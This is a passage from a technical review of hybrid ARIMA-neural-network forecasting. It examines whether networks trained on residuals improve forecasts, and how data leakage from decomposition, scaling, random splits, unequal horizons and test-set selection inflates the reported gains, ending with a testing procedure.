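Proponents object that the usual test, checking ARIMA's residuals for autocorrelation, is too weak. Nascimento Pereira, Tadeu Scarpin and Teixeira Júnior (2016), in *Time Series Forecasting by Using a Neural ARIMA Model*, argue that ARIMA can guarantee only that the residuals are uncorrelated, although forecasters often assume the residuals are independent.

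They are right about the difference, as a simple example shows. Suppose a coin toss each day pushes a shop's sales one unit above or below ARIMA's forecast. If the two previous tosses had the same result, sales are also 0.2 units higher, and if they had different results, sales are 0.2 units lower:

$$r_t = \varepsilon_t + 0.2\,\varepsilon_{t-1}\varepsilon_{t-2}, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \pm 1$$

Yesterday's residual alone doesn't help predict today's, because the toss the day before was equally likely to match yesterday's or differ from it. The same is true of every other single past residual, so all the autocorrelations are zero and no weighted sum of past residuals predicts better than always predicting zero. But each day's toss can be read from the sign of its residual, so a network can learn to predict 0.2 after two residuals with the same sign and −0.2 after two with different signs.

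This pattern accounts for 0.04 of a total variance of 1.04, or just under 4 per cent. It affects the residual every day, but a network with an estimation variance of 6 per cent would add more error than it removed.

### What nonlinearity tests detect

Some researchers test ARIMA's residuals for a nonlinear pattern before adding a network. A popular choice is the BDS test, which Broock, Scheinkman and colleagues (1996) describe in *A test for independence based on the correlation dimension*. It counts how often short sequences of residuals nearly repeat. Suppose 30 per cent of pairs of residuals lie within a chosen distance of each other. If the residuals are independent, about 9 per cent of pairs of two-day sequences should be that close on both days. A much higher share means that some sequences recur more often than chance would explain.

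The BDS test detects almost any kind of dependence, including a linear pattern that ARIMA missed. A rejection doesn't identify which alternative is true (Weisstein, *BDS Test*).

The neural-network test is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, define a series as linear if its average value given the past is a weighted sum of past values. Their test fits a linear autoregression and feeds its inputs into ten or twenty hidden units with random weights, so the network needs no training. It condenses the hidden units' outputs into two or three variables, then regresses the autoregression's residuals on these variables and the original inputs. The test statistic is the number of observations times the $R^2$ of that regression.

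Lee and colleagues compared several tests on simulated series. The table gives the percentage of series on which two of the tests rejected linearity at the 5 per cent level. They quote the BDS figures from earlier simulations.

| Simulated series | Neural-network test, 50 values | Neural-network test, 200 values | BDS test, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
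| Bilinear: past value times past shock | 27.7 | 58.0 | 98.8 |
| Threshold: coefficient depends on size of last value | 32.2 | 79.8 | 14.5 |
| Smooth nonlinear autoregression | 9.0 | 20.4 | 5.9 |

Like the coin-toss example, the bilinear series has the same autocorrelations as white noise. The BDS test nearly always detected it but usually missed the threshold series, which the neural-network test detected more often. With only 50 values, the neural-network test missed most of the nonlinear series. Passing one test on a short series is therefore weak evidence that the errors contain no pattern a network could learn.

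The neural-network test's result also depends on its random weights. Lee and colleagues ran the test five times with different random weights on monthly changes in the US three-month Treasury bill rate and got p-values ranging from 0.001 to 0.243. They recommend combining several runs and correcting for the number of tests.

A network may not forecast better even when a test rejects linearity. With 200 residuals and two condensed variables, an $R^2$ of 3 per cent is enough for significance. A regression with two extra coefficients might be able to use a pattern that weak, but a network with dozens of weights probably couldn't.

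### Predictable size, unpredictable direction

Financial residuals raise a further problem, because large errors tend to follow large errors. The standard description is an ARCH model (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), in which the variance of today's error depends on the size of yesterday's:

$$r_t = \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 r_{t-1}^2$$

Here $z_t$ is independent noise with mean zero. After a large error, the next one is also likely to be large, but it is as likely to be positive as negative, and its average given the past is still zero. So $g$ is zero, and any nonzero correction raises the MSE, however strongly the sizes of the errors depend on one another. This dependence helps set a range around the forecast or estimate risk, but it doesn't improve the forecast itself.

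Bisaglia and Gerolimetto (2014), in *Testing for (non)linearity in economic time series*, confirm that ARCH errors have zero autocovariance and that heavy tails like theirs are common in financial data. According to Lee and colleagues, ARCH effects alone make the BDS test reject in large samples even when the mean is linear. These effects can also distort the error rate of the neural-network test unless the researcher adjusts the test. Lee and colleagues therefore do not treat their rejections on five US economic series as proof of nonlinearity in the mean. A BDS rejection on the residuals of share prices or exchange rates is thus a poor reason to add a network that predicts those residuals.

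### Linear patterns that ARIMA missed

A network can also improve on ARIMA when the series is entirely linear. Suppose that sales follow

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

and a forecaster fits an autoregression with only one lag. Its coefficient will be about 0.71, because the first lag partly stands in for the missing second one. About 9 per cent of the variance of its errors is then predictable from the past. A network trained on those residuals could lower the MSE by up to 9 per cent, and its designer might conclude that sales contain a nonlinear pattern. Adding the second lag to the autoregression would give the same gain for one extra coefficient, with much less estimation variance.

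To separate the two explanations, a researcher can train a linear regression on the same past residuals as the network and compare the two corrections. If the regression gives most of the improvement, the network has mainly corrected for a badly chosen ARIMA model. The usual comparison of ARIMA, a network and their hybrid can't show this.

### Fitted residuals and realised residuals

The network in a residual hybrid usually trains on ARIMA's fitted residuals, which are its errors on the data used to estimate its coefficients. When the hybrid is used to forecast, the network receives ARIMA's errors on new data, which are usually larger.

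Fitted residuals and later forecast errors can also have different patterns. Least squares makes the fitted residuals uncorrelated with the model's inputs, but later errors may be correlated with them. For example, if customers' behaviour changes, ARIMA may forecast too low for weeks. The fitted residuals average about zero, so the network may never have been trained on such a run of errors.

Fitted residuals and realised errors differ little in size when a small ARIMA model is fitted to a long series. With two coefficients and 100 observations, the variance of the fitted residuals is about 2 per cent below that of the noise, and the variance of the realised errors is about 2 per cent above it. The difference can be much larger when the first model is a network, as in hybrids that apply the network before ARIMA.

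In *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, Berger (2025) simulated 1,280 daily returns whose mean followed a linear ARMA process and whose variance changed over time. He used the first 1,024 for training and validation and the last 256 for testing. The best-fitting four-layer LSTM had an RMSE of 0.207 on the training period and 0.393 on the test period. A one-layer LSTM had RMSEs of 0.308 and 0.307 on the same periods. A second model trained on the four-layer network's training-period residuals would have learned from errors about half the size of those it had to correct.

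Berger's LSTMs also left linear autocorrelation in their residuals, even though the only pattern in the mean was linear. A plain recurrent network with one layer of 50 units left none, and its test RMSE was 0.253. So a complicated network can miss a pattern that a simple model captures, and an ARIMA correction might then help the network, though Berger did not test hybrids.

One remedy for the mismatch is to train the second model on errors from held-out data. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes how to do this for time series. With 120 months of data and three folds of twelve months, the researcher fits the first model on 84 months and forecasts the next twelve, then repeats this with 96 and 108 months. The second model trains on the resulting 36 forecasts and the actual values for those months.

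This makes the training errors more like those the second model will have to predict in use, but it leaves far fewer of them. With 36 examples, even a small network would have high estimation variance. The remedy is therefore most practical with long series or many related ones.

### A volatility experiment in which the network did harm

Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, directly tested whether a good linear model leaves residuals that a network can use. They took hourly prices from January 2020 to January 2023 for three US index funds (SPY, QQQ and IWM) and two shares (AMD and ExxonMobil), with about 4,600 observations per asset. They forecast volatility one hour ahead, measuring it as the logarithm of the sum of the last six squared hourly returns.

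Lian and colleagues first used a HAR (heterogeneous autoregressive) model, a linear regression on the latest value, the average of the last three values and the average of the last six. This is effectively an autoregression with six lags but only three slope coefficients. They estimated it on the first 60 per cent of the data and re-estimated it every six hours. They then trained an LSTM on its fitted residuals and added the LSTM's prediction to the HAR forecast. As a control, they trained the same kind of LSTM on the volatility series itself.

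Within the training windows, the HAR model's residuals had about 82 per cent less variance than the target, and the correlation between neighbouring residuals was only 0.009. The realised forecast errors had about 74 per cent less variance than the target. The forecasts were still worse on every asset, although these diagnostics on their own might suggest that the linear model had prepared the data well for the network.

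| Asset | HAR, MSE | HAR plus LSTM, MSE | LSTM alone, MSE | Change from adding the LSTM to HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPY | 0.3071 | 0.3443 | 0.2711 | +12% |
| QQQ | 0.3175 | 0.3644 | 0.2552 | +15% |
| IWM | 0.2612 | 0.3192 | 0.2263 | +22% |
| AMD | 0.2959 | 0.3599 | 0.2538 | +22% |
| ExxonMobil | 0.3430 | 0.4093 | 0.3180 | +19% |
| Average | 0.3049 | 0.3594 | 0.2649 | +18% |

The increase was statistically significant on all five assets in Diebold-Mariano tests, and remained so when Lian and colleagues changed the allowance for correlated errors. The five results aren't fully independent, since US shares and index funds tend to move together, but the direction is clear. On average, the hybrid did worse than the naive forecast, while HAR did better. The hybrid also took 353 seconds to run, compared with 3 seconds for HAR.

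In terms of the condition above, the network's estimation variance exceeded the predictable variance by 18 per cent of HAR's MSE. That is plausible, since even the smallest LSTM had more than 1,100 weights. Lian and colleagues used no validation data to decide when to stop training, and they continued for up to five passes through the data at every update. With about 300 updates, that could add up to 1,500 passes, which raises the risk of fitting noise. The LSTM also trained on fitted residuals but received realised ones when forecasting.

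### What the network missed

The residuals contained a pattern. Errors six hours apart had a correlation of about −0.35 in the training data and −0.37 in the forecasts. Lian and colleagues don't attribute this to any single cause, but the overlapping target is a likely cause. Suppose the squared return is 1 in every hour except one, when it is 10. The six-hour sum jumps from 6 to 15, then falls back six hours later, when the large return leaves the window. The HAR model forecasts too low when the sum jumps and probably too high when it falls.

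A correlation of −0.37 implies that a one-coefficient linear correction based on the error six hours earlier could lower HAR's MSE by about 14 per cent, to roughly 0.26, which would match the LSTM trained on the raw series. This is only an estimate, because Lian and colleagues don't report such a correction. It is plausible because the correlation was similar in the training and forecast errors, and one coefficient is easy to estimate from thousands of hours of data.

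The LSTM could have learned the same rule if it had received at least six past residuals. Lian and colleagues tried histories of 5, 10 and 20 residuals and write that they did not select the longer ones. The reported hybrids therefore seem to have used only five, which leaves out the sixth, the most informative. The longer histories included it but gave higher errors, so the network apparently did not learn this simple linear rule well enough to make up for the noise it had fitted.

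The overlap affects the other results too. Each target shares five of its six squared returns with the previous one, so even the naive forecast removes over 70 per cent of the variance. HAR removes only a little more, at 74 per cent. Part of the raw-series LSTM's lead may also come from learning when large returns drop out of the window, which wouldn't help with a target that doesn't overlap.

Lian and colleagues chose each network's size and history by its error on the same period used for the final comparison, which favours both the hybrid and the LSTM alone. The hybrid lost even with the best of nine settings, so the evidence against it is stronger. The same selection makes the LSTM's result less convincing, although it probably doesn't explain an error 13 per cent below HAR's.

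The study provides less evidence about ARIMA itself. Its ARIMA model had an MSE of 0.585, compared with about 0.33 for the naive forecast, and an autoregression with five lags did almost as badly. That autoregression could have matched the naive forecast by giving the latest value a weight of one and the others zero, so its poor result suggests a problem in how the researchers fitted or updated these models. They also didn't train a network on ARIMA's residuals. The experiment shows that a residual LSTM can make a reasonable linear model's forecasts much worse, but a smaller or more carefully trained network might have done better.

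### Where residual learning has worked

Other recent experiments have corrected a model's errors successfully. In *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, Xie, Hua and colleagues (2025) first model an existing forecaster's errors with ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small. A small network then adds a nonlinear correction. For each variable and horizon, they apply a correction only if it lowered the error on validation data.

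They compared this selective method with applying the correction everywhere. The table shows the MSE for three cases. The first two use DLinear, a linear forecaster, on hourly data from an electricity transformer, and the third uses a neural network called TimesNet on weather data.

| Forecasting task | No correction | Applied everywhere | Ridge only, selective | Ridge and network, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
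| Transformer, 96 steps | 0.3962 | 0.4665 | 0.3941 | 0.3780 |
| Transformer, 336 steps | 0.4874 | 0.6328 | 0.4920 | 0.4612 |
| Weather, 96 steps | 0.1685 | 0.1803 | 0.1626 | 0.1408 |

In the first case, applying the correction everywhere raised the MSE by 18 per cent, about as much as in Lian and colleagues' experiment. The selective version lowered it by 5 per cent. The table comes from one random start, but in a broader test the selective method lowered the average MSE in 26 of 28 combinations of data set and forecaster. The median reduction was only about 2 per cent, though reductions were much larger on electricity, road traffic and weather data.

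The nonlinear part did contribute here. On the electricity data, DLinear's MSE was 0.198, ridge regression alone reduced it to 0.192, and the full method reduced it to 0.173. But nearly half of that gain disappeared when Xie and colleagues stopped the corrector from using related series. DLinear forecasts each series from its own past, so the related series gave the corrector extra information, which a network that receives only ARIMA's residuals would not have.

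A nearly linear correction can improve forecasts. *MORA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects the forecasts of six models, five of them neural networks, mainly with ridge regressions and simple extrapolations. These estimate the average level of each part of the forecast period, and MORA moves the original forecast towards that estimate. Li and colleagues note that estimation error can cancel the gain, so they scale each correction by its reliability and fit it using held-out forecasts. The MSE fell in 96 per cent of 288 cases, by an average of 7 per cent on long-horizon data and 28 per cent on short-horizon traffic data.

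The errors of modern forecasters are often predictable, but a mostly linear method can capture much of the pattern. Some of the gain may also come from giving the forecast more history. For three time-series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many series, correction reduced the error by an average of 24 per cent when the models received 96 past values but 7 per cent when they received 512. The corrector could also use a seasonal pattern estimated from the whole training period, which matters less when the forecaster itself receives more data.

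New information also helps in Yin, Xie and colleagues' *DeCo* (2026), which forecasts traffic flow, road occupancy and speed with separate models. A small network then corrects each forecast using recent observations and forecasts of all three variables. Yin and colleagues train the network on held-out forecasts because the models' errors on the training data are too small to be representative. With one model per variable, the correction lowered the mean absolute error by a median of 2.1 per cent.

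The source of the gains is harder to identify in Besher, Panja and colleagues (2025), *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory*. Their first stage is a version of ARIMA for series in which shocks fade very slowly. They report that their hybrid consistently forecasts the exchange rates of Brazil, Russia, India and China better than a broad range of other models. But the network receives the exchange rate itself and economic data such as oil prices and interest rates, as well as the residuals, so the hybrid's gains could come from a nonlinear response to any of these inputs.

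*One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (2026) tests whether a corrector has learned a real pattern. The researchers trained some correctors on residuals in shuffled order and others on random noise. The correctors trained on shuffled residuals did not lower the original model's error, and those trained on noise raised it. Few papers on ARIMA hybrids include such a control, although it requires only one more training run.

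## Whether reported gains come from faulty testing

Several common testing faults lower a hybrid's measured error or raise that of competing models, so a hybrid can show a large gain even if its network has learned nothing useful. Some faults let the forecast use future information, which is called data leakage. Others put ARIMA at a disadvantage or let researchers choose the best model after seeing the results. Many of the largest gains in this literature come from hybrids that split a series into components before forecasting it, and these hybrids are unusually easy to test incorrectly.

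### Splitting a series into components

A decomposition hybrid splits a series into smoother and rougher components, forecasts each separately and adds up the forecasts, in the hope that each component is easier to predict than the whole series.

Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) extracts the fastest fluctuations in a series first. It draws one smooth curve through the peaks and another through the troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves from the series. Repeating this a few times leaves a component that swings quickly around zero. EMD removes this component from the original series and starts again on the rest, extracting slower and slower components until only a trend is left.

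Wavelets do something similar with blocks of fixed length. The simplest kind replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their average and half their difference, so sales of 108 and 110 become 109 and 1. It then does the same to the averages, which gives components for changes over two days, four days, eight days and so on. Some researchers use wavelets only to remove noise, by deleting the small differences and rebuilding the series.

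A component's value at one moment can depend on later values. This doesn't matter when analysing a complete recording, but it is a serious problem in forecasting because the later values aren't yet known. Whether today's value is a peak depends on tomorrow's value, and a wavelet block that contains today's value may also contain tomorrow's.

### How tomorrow's value gets into today's component

A centred moving average shows the problem with little arithmetic. For the shop in the first section, which had sales of 100 on day 0, it averages each day's sales with those of the day before and the day after.

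| Day | Sales | Centred three-day average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 102.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 102 | 104.7 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 108 | 106.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 110 | 107.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 105 | needs day 6 | – |

Suppose a researcher computes these averages for the whole series and then "forecasts" day 5 from what the table shows for day 4. The average for day 4 is (108 + 110 + 105) ÷ 3, so

$$y_5 = 3 \times 107.67 - 110 - 108 = 105$$

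The forecast is perfect, and a linear regression could learn the rule from a few examples. Using only the smooth component's past values doesn't solve the problem. Its latest step, from 106.7 to 107.7, equals a third of the difference between sales on day 5 and day 2, so it also depends on the value to be forecast.

On the evening of day 4, the shop can't compute this average. It could use the average of the last two days, 109, and revise it to 107.7 a day later. Researchers call this problem the boundary effect, and all the common decompositions have some version of it at the end of the data. A trailing average, which uses only today and earlier days, avoids it but lags behind the series.

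According to Hewamalage and colleagues, smoothing or decomposing the whole series before splitting it into training and test data is an indirect form of leakage. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) includes a proof that the components of one type of wavelet decomposition use values from before and after each date. The fault is widespread. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites fifteen studies that decompose all the data before splitting it.

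### The pound-dollar series

Büyükşahin and Ertekin, whose rerun on the sunspot and lynx data is described above, also tested six methods on the weekly pound-dollar exchange rate, with and without EMD. They forecast each of the last 52 weeks of the series one week ahead.

| Method | MASE without EMD | MASE with EMD | Fall in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.103 | 0.370 | 90% |
| Network | 1.085 | 0.481 | 84% |
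| Zhang's hybrid | 1.087 | 0.362 | 90% |
| Khashei and Bijari's hybrid | 1.028 | 0.370 | 88% |
| Babu and Reddy's hybrid | 1.104 | 0.373 | 90% |
| Büyükşahin and Ertekin's hybrid | 1.025 | 0.358 | 89% |

Without EMD, every method's average error was larger than the average weekly change in the rate. With EMD, most of the errors were just over a third of that change. Forecasts with an MSE 90 per cent lower than a random walk's account for about nine-tenths of the variance of weekly currency movements, and a trader using them would be right about the direction in roughly nine weeks out of ten. Büyükşahin and Ertekin themselves cite a paper on the "unbeatable random walk" in exchange rates.

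Büyükşahin and Ertekin describe using EMD to decompose the original series, then forecasting each component and adding the forecasts. Nothing in the description suggests that they repeated the decomposition at each of the 52 forecast dates. Leakage is therefore an inferred explanation for the gain, but the pattern of results supports it. EMD lowered ARIMA's MSE by 57 per cent on lynx, 68 per cent on sunspots, 76 per cent on electricity prices and 90 per cent on the pound. A method that found real patterns should help least on an exchange rate, which has so few to find. Büyükşahin and Ertekin instead attribute the gain to EMD resolving the high volatility of such series, but that alone would not make next week's movement predictable.

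Nearly all of the improvement also came from EMD. When every method used the EMD components, the best hybrid's average error was only 3 per cent below ARIMA's. Even if the decomposition were sound, these results would be only weak evidence for adding a neural network to ARIMA.

The ARIMA figure without EMD, a MASE of 1.103, is also odd. Büyükşahin and Ertekin chose a random walk as their ARIMA model, so its forecast is last week's rate and its MASE should be close to 1. Their formula divides by the average weekly change within the test year, which leaves out the step from the last training week to the first test week. That step would have to be more than six times the average weekly change to produce a MASE of 1.103. If it was, the naive forecast's own error includes the jump, and their hybrid beat the naive forecast by 7 per cent. If not, the model or the calculation contains a mistake,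 and all six methods did worse than the naive forecast.

### Scoring against a smoothed target

Zeng and Khushi (2020), in *Wavelet Denoising and Attention-based RNN-ARIMA Model to Predict Forex Price*, used wavelets to remove noise from 75,000 five-minute dollar-yen prices. They then forecast the price with a recurrent network and used ARIMA to forecast the network's residuals. Noise removal raised the share of correct direction forecasts from 48 to 49 per cent, slightly worse than chance, to between 61 and 74 per cent across four kinds of network. The hybrid, also with noise removal, reached 76 per cent. Removing noise cut the LSTM's RMSE by 97 per cent.

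Zeng and Khushi don't say that they repeated the noise removal at each forecast date, so future prices may have entered the inputs. They also don't make clear whether they scored the forecasts against the real prices or the smoothed ones, and this second fault could produce such results on its own. Suppose the price is a pure random walk and a researcher smooths it with a three-step average. Neighbouring changes in the smoothed series share two of their three price movements, so their correlation is 2/3. With normally distributed movements, the rule "it will keep going the same way" is then right with probability

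$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(2/3)}{\pi} \approx 0.73$$

The rule is right about the smoothed series 73 per cent of the time but has no value for trading at the real price. A trailing average, which uses only past data, gives the same result, so this fault can occur without any future data.

### What survives when the decomposition is honest

Hydrologists examined this problem early because many of them forecast river flow with decomposition hybrids. *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform* (Du, Zhao and Lei, 2017) concludes that components computed from the whole series contain future values and produce falsely low errors. *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting* (Zuo, Luo and colleagues, 2020) summarises other work with similar conclusions. A 2015 study by a different Zhang compared the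 same decomposition models with and without access to later data and suggested that they may not suit practical forecasting. Fang and others concluded in 2019 that empirical mode decomposition (EMD) is unsuitable for practical forecasting.

Zuo and colleagues then ran their own experiment on 66 years of monthly flow at three stations on China's Wei River. They first showed that adding one month to a 791-month record completely changed the components' most recent values, which forecasters depend on, but barely changed the older ones.

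They combined five decompositions with support vector regression, a machine-learning method that is not a neural network. They added the test months one at a time and decomposed the longer series each time. The score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for always predicting the average flow. The table compares each hybrid's score with plain ARIMA's for forecasts one month ahead.

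| Decomposition | One month ahead | Seven months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Variational mode decomposition | +139% | +132% |
| Singular spectrum analysis | +136% | +104% |
| Ordinary wavelets | +134% | −93% |
| Ensemble EMD, which averages many noisy runs | −48% | −125% |
| Boundary-corrected wavelets | −51% | −84% |

In the reported results, the first two decompositions keep a large gain and the last two do worse than ARIMA. The first row is hard to believe, though, because it implies that a forecast of river flow seven months ahead, based only on past flow, is almost as accurate as a forecast for next month and far more accurate than ARIMA's.

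The test procedure may explain why accuracy barely falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. Zuo and colleagues take the last sample from each lengthened series as the test case "since the predicted target of this sample belongs to the validation period". If the target is the newest month in that series, as the wording implies, the decomposition had already used it. For a seven-month horizon, it would also have used the six months before the target. This is an inference from the description. When they instead built the test inputs only from the component values available at each date, accuracy was clearly lower on the test years than in calibration.

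The boundary-corrected wavelets provide the most reliable test, because their components at a given date don't change when new data arrive. With them, the gain disappeared entirely. The result covers only one river and one forecasting method, so careful decomposition may still help elsewhere.

Quilty (2018), in *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework*, provides a more favourable case. In work published the same year, Quilty and Jan Adamowski had identified three faults in wavelet forecasting: using future data, choosing the number of levels and the type of wavelet badly, and dividing the data wrongly. The remedy is to use wavelets that need no future data and to discard the values that the start of the record distorts. With a filter of length $J$ and $L$ levels, this removes $(2^L-1)(J-1)+1$ values. At four levels, a filter of length 20 removes 286 of the Wei River's 792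 months, while the shortest filter removes only 16.

Forecasts of Montreal's daily water demand that followed these rules beat many benchmarks, including during the heatwave of July 2010. Quilty's full system also averaged over several wavelets and models, so the wavelets may not account for all of the improvement. But Bašta (2018), in *Time series forecasting with a prior wavelet-based denoising step*, found that removing noise first did not generally improve forecasts, even with a cross-validated threshold for deciding what counts as noise.

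*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) describes three other remedies: extending the series with a simple forecast before decomposing it, decomposing only a moving window of recent values, and decomposing all the data up to each date but passing only the latest part to the model. *VMDNet* (2025) uses the moving window, so each input contains only values known at the time. These methods stop the leak, but the newest component values are still the least reliable.

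### A decomposition hybrid from 2026

The fault still appears in new work, nearly a decade after the hydrologists' warnings. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM*, forecast next-day prices for two Chinese share indices, the S&P 500, Apple and Alphabet. They split each series with a refined version of EMD, smooth the roughest component and forecast the components with LSTMs whose memory fades faster when prices are volatile. In 2023, the test year, the hybrid's RMSE was 61 to 69 per cent lower than a plain LSTM's and 9 to 24 per cent lower than that of the best of eleven benchmarks.

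Lu and Zhang base their scaling on the training data alone, which they say prevents leakage. But their algorithm explicitly decomposes the whole series from 2010 to 2023, then applies the division into training and test periods to the resulting components. The inputs for a day in March 2023 can therefore reflect prices from April. Lu and Zhang did not repeat the test with a fresh decomposition each day, so we can only infer how much of the gain this explains. Their list of limitations doesn't mention the problem.

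None of the eleven benchmarks is a naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's price, but its error can be estimated. The S&P 500 rose by about 24 per cent in 2023. Combined with the daily Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.108 that Lu and Zhang report for holding the index, this implies a daily standard deviation of about 0.8 per cent. The naive forecast's average error would then be roughly 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.84 per cent for the plain LSTM and 0.26 per cent for the hybrid. So the LSTM, the main point of comparison, was probably worse than the naive forecast, and the hybrid was better by a margin that is hard to believe for a major share index.

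The trading simulation also suggests faulty testing. Buying whenever the model forecast a rise gave daily Sharpe ratios of 0.54 to 0.66, or about 8.5 to 10.5 annualized. Investors usually consider an annual ratio of 2 excellent. Lu and Zhang call their figures an upper bound because they ignore trading costs, but costs are probably the smaller problem. Without decomposition, the LSTM's average ratio was about zero.

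Leakage did not always improve the forecasts. With ensemble EMD, the plain LSTM did worse on all five series than it did without decomposition, and ensemble EMD also did worse than ARIMA on the Wei River. Future information in the components evidently helps only when the model can extract it. Lu and Zhang's redesigned LSTM may also have some merit, since its RMSE was 2 to 18 per cent lower than the plain LSTM's when neither used decomposition and so neither had this leak.

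### Scaling, shared series and random splits

Networks usually train on data scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop's sales ranged from 80 to 110 in training and later rose to 150. The value 110 becomes 1 if scaled by the training data, but 0.43 if scaled by the whole series. Scaling by the whole series therefore leaks the fact that sales will go much higher. ARIMA needs no such scaling, so only the network and the hybrid benefit. The leak is usually much smaller than with decomposition, because scaling uses only the minimum and maximum of the series, which don't show when the rise will come.

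Hewamalage and colleagues describe two less obvious ways that information from the test period can leak into training. Summary features of a series, such as the strength of its trend, leak information if the researcher computes them over all the data. A global model, which is trained on many series at once, can also learn about one series' future from another. For example, if a network trains on one shop's sales up to December and is then tested on a neighbouring shop's sales in November, its training data may already reflect November's cold spell.

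Splitting the data at random is a cruder fault. A network with three lags trains on rows that each contain three past values and the next value, which is the target. If the row for day 50 lands in the test set, its target is also an input in the rows for days 51, 52 and 53, most of which are probably in the training set. The network then fills gaps between known days instead of forecasting. Researchers normally fit ARIMA in time order, so it doesn't get this advantage. Zuo and colleagues shuffled their data to choose model settings but held out the final decade, so the shuffling could distort only that choice.

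### Unequal forecast horizons

Forecasting software makes it easy to accidentally give ARIMA a harder test than the neural network. For example, a researcher fits ARIMA once, uses it to forecast the next 52 values, and compares these with a network's 52 predictions. But the network receives the last few actual values before each prediction, so it always forecasts one step ahead, while ARIMA forecasts up to 52 steps ahead.

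The size of this advantage is easy to work out for a random walk whose weekly changes have variance $\sigma^2$. The error variance $h$ steps ahead is $h\sigma^2$, so ARIMA's average MSE over the year is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{52}(1 + 2 + \dots + 52) = 26.5\,\sigma^2$$

A network that has learned only to repeat the latest value has an MSE of $\sigma^2$. Its RMSE is 81 per cent lower than ARIMA's, although the two models make the same forecast when given the same information. The advantage is smaller on a series that returns quickly to its average, at about 13 per cent for an autoregression with one lag and a coefficient of 0.5.

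The usual sign of this fault is a chart where the ARIMA forecast is flat across the test period. Zeng and Khushi repeat the common complaint that ARIMA's forecasts settle at the mean of the series after a few steps. Any good forecast of a stationary series approaches the mean as the horizon grows, but ARIMA's forecasts would not settle there if the model received each new value. The fault is easy to fix because a fitted ARIMA model can take in new values without re-estimating its coefficients.

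Leakage can also occur when every method gets the same inputs. If a hospital has to plan admissions twelve months ahead, a test that gives the model admissions from the month before the one being forecast makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

### Picking the winner after the test

Researchers who try many versions of a network and report the one with the lowest test error are using the test set as a validation set. Suppose 256 configurations are equally good, but their test errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. If the results were independent, the best one would look about 8 per cent better than it is. Similar configurations make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it can easily exceed the gains of 1 to 5 per cent that many papers report. An ARIMA model chosen by an information criterion doesn't have this bias, because the choice doesn't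 depend on test error.

Choosing the best of many random starting weights has the same effect. The best of 30 starts is typically about two standard deviations better than the average one. On the US hardware series described earlier, picking the best start made the network look better than the linear model, although the network's average error was higher. Averaging the errors of many runs, as Büyükşahin and Ertekin did, avoids this problem. A forecaster can also average the forecasts from all the starts, which requires no knowledge of the future and usually lowers the error.

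Luck affects the ranking more when models are compared on a single short test period. If ARIMA, a neural network and a hybrid are equally good, the hybrid will come first in a third of test periods. If a researcher tests five equally good hybrids against the two single models, one of the hybrids will come first in about five out of seven test periods. Those results are more likely to reach journals than the ones where a single model comes first.

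A naive benchmark and a significance test each catch some of these problems. Comparing models with a naive forecast can show that they are all weak, and would probably show this for Lu and Zhang's plain LSTM. A Diebold-Mariano test guards against mistaking a small chance difference over a few dozen points for a real gain, but Büyükşahin and Ertekin don't report one. The test can't detect leakage. Lu and Zhang's hybrid passed all 55 of its tests at the 1 per cent level, but a forecast that uses the values it is meant to predict should pass, because it really is more accurate on those data. The usual test also doesn't correct for choosing the best model on the same data.

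### A sound testing procedure

The steps below, done in order, avoid all of these faults. They combine the advice of Hewamalage and colleagues with the later rules for decomposition hybrids.

1. Decide on the horizon, the error measure and how often new values arrive, according to how someone will use the forecast. Apply the same conditions to every method.
2. Divide the data in time order, with a test period long enough to include several seasons and some unusual periods. Use more than one series if possible.
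3. List the benchmarks in advance. They should include the naive or seasonal naive forecast, a well-tuned ARIMA model, exponential smoothing, the network alone and the plain average of ARIMA and the network. For a decomposition hybrid, add ARIMA applied to the same components, to show what the network contributes.
4. Choose all settings on validation data, with a similar effort for each method, and then fix them. Decide how to combine the random starts at this stage too.
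5. Move through the test period with rolling origins. At each one, redo the scaling, smoothing, decomposition and feature calculations with only the data available by then. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* states the standard precisely: the target must not enter the inputs, the scaling, the decomposition or the model selection. The cost is usually bearable. Lu and Zhang's whole system took about 18 minutes per series, so even rerunning and retraining it for each of 250 trading days would take roughly three days.
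6. Score the forecasts against the original values, never against a smoothed version.
7. Check for leaks before trusting the scores. Replace every value after a forecast origin with nonsense and run the procedure again. The forecast for that origin should not change. Then run everything on simulated random walks, where a method that consistently beats the naive forecast must be using future data or an unequal comparison.
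8. Report every method's error relative to the naive forecast, by horizon and by series, along with the spread across random starts. Test the differences for significance, with a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons, and include the series on which the hybrid lost.

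## Finance: prices, exchange rates and volatility

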